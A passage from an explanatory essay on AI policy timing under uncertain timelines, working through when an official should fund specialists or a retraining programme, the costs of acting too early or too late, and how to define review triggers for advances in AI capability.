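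The authors think direct work against AI takeover has the most leverage if AI comes near the early end of the next two to ten years, because skilled people who can start immediately may still be able to help in time. Money has the most leverage near the late end, because new projects can't absorb tens of billions of dollars quickly. Work on making the future better, assuming AI doesn't take over, probably matters most if AI is more than ten years away.

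The official shouldn't rely on the exact figures, since the authors say they could have rated the early world highest if they had made the estimates on another day. The probability of each world also matters, not just the leverage. If a researcher would do 50% more good in the early world but considers the later one four times as likely, she should give the later one more weight.

### Acting now or waiting for a sign

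Ord argues that officials shouldn't wait for the uncertainty to end, because it probably won't end until transformative AI is upon them, when only blunt and hasty measures will be left. That is a good argument against waiting for certainty, but waiting for better evidence can still make sense.

Suppose the adviser's forecast is 30%, and she gives AI a 40% chance of reaching a research milestone due in a year. Her forecast will rise to 60% if AI reaches it and fall to 10% if it doesn't. Hiring the specialists costs 1 now, or 3 if done in a hurry next year. The retraining programme costs 5 now or 6 next year. Each avoids a loss of 20.

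| | Specialists | Retraining programme |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of acting now | 1 | 5 |
| Expected cost of waiting a year | 2.4 | 3.6 |

If the official waits, there is a 40% chance that AI reaches the milestone and he pays the higher price. If AI doesn't reach it, he does without the measure and accepts a 10% chance of losing 20. He should hire the specialists now but wait on the retraining programme, even though 30% is above its threshold of 25%. A 5% chance that AI arrives during the year would add at most 1 to the cost of waiting, which wouldn't change either decision.

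Acting too early can do harm that never appears in a budget. Sarma and colleagues list rules that favour large companies over start-ups, limits on defensive uses of AI, and research that never begins. Acting too late could let companies release dangerous systems without safeguards and lead governments to regulate in a panic. Harm from acting late is easier to see and to blame on someone, so officials may give too little weight to harm from acting early. Sarma and colleagues also warn that pointing to a possible catastrophe can justify almost any amount of precaution. In the first table, the official can guard against this by counting lost medical research and other lost benefits among the harms of stopping data centres.

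They advise starting with measures that would be useful whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as hiring technical experts, learning to evaluate AI systems and building forums for international coordination. The timing of other measures should depend on the kind of problem. Governments should base security measures on what AI can do in the laboratory, before companies release it. Governments can support workers as job losses appear, but need years to pass the laws and build the offices that deliver that support. The official should therefore draft the retraining law now and postpone most of the spending.

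Sarma and colleagues also recommend contingency plans for AGI arriving soon, much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. They want governments to choose in advance which developments would make them reassess their plans, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks unaided or substantially automating more than half of AI research. But they caution against letting these developments trigger policies automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, but no single one changed policy much, and people dispute what each threshold means when AI reaches it.

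A trigger can still require the official to hold a meeting. The software project example needs tighter wording first, because Redwood Research found that AI can complete much longer projects when the results are easy to check. He could specify twenty projects chosen at random from a company's real work, each of which would take an engineer three weeks, and name an outside group to judge the results. If AI completed at least half, his ministry would have thirty days to decide whether to fund the retraining programme, with the law already drafted.
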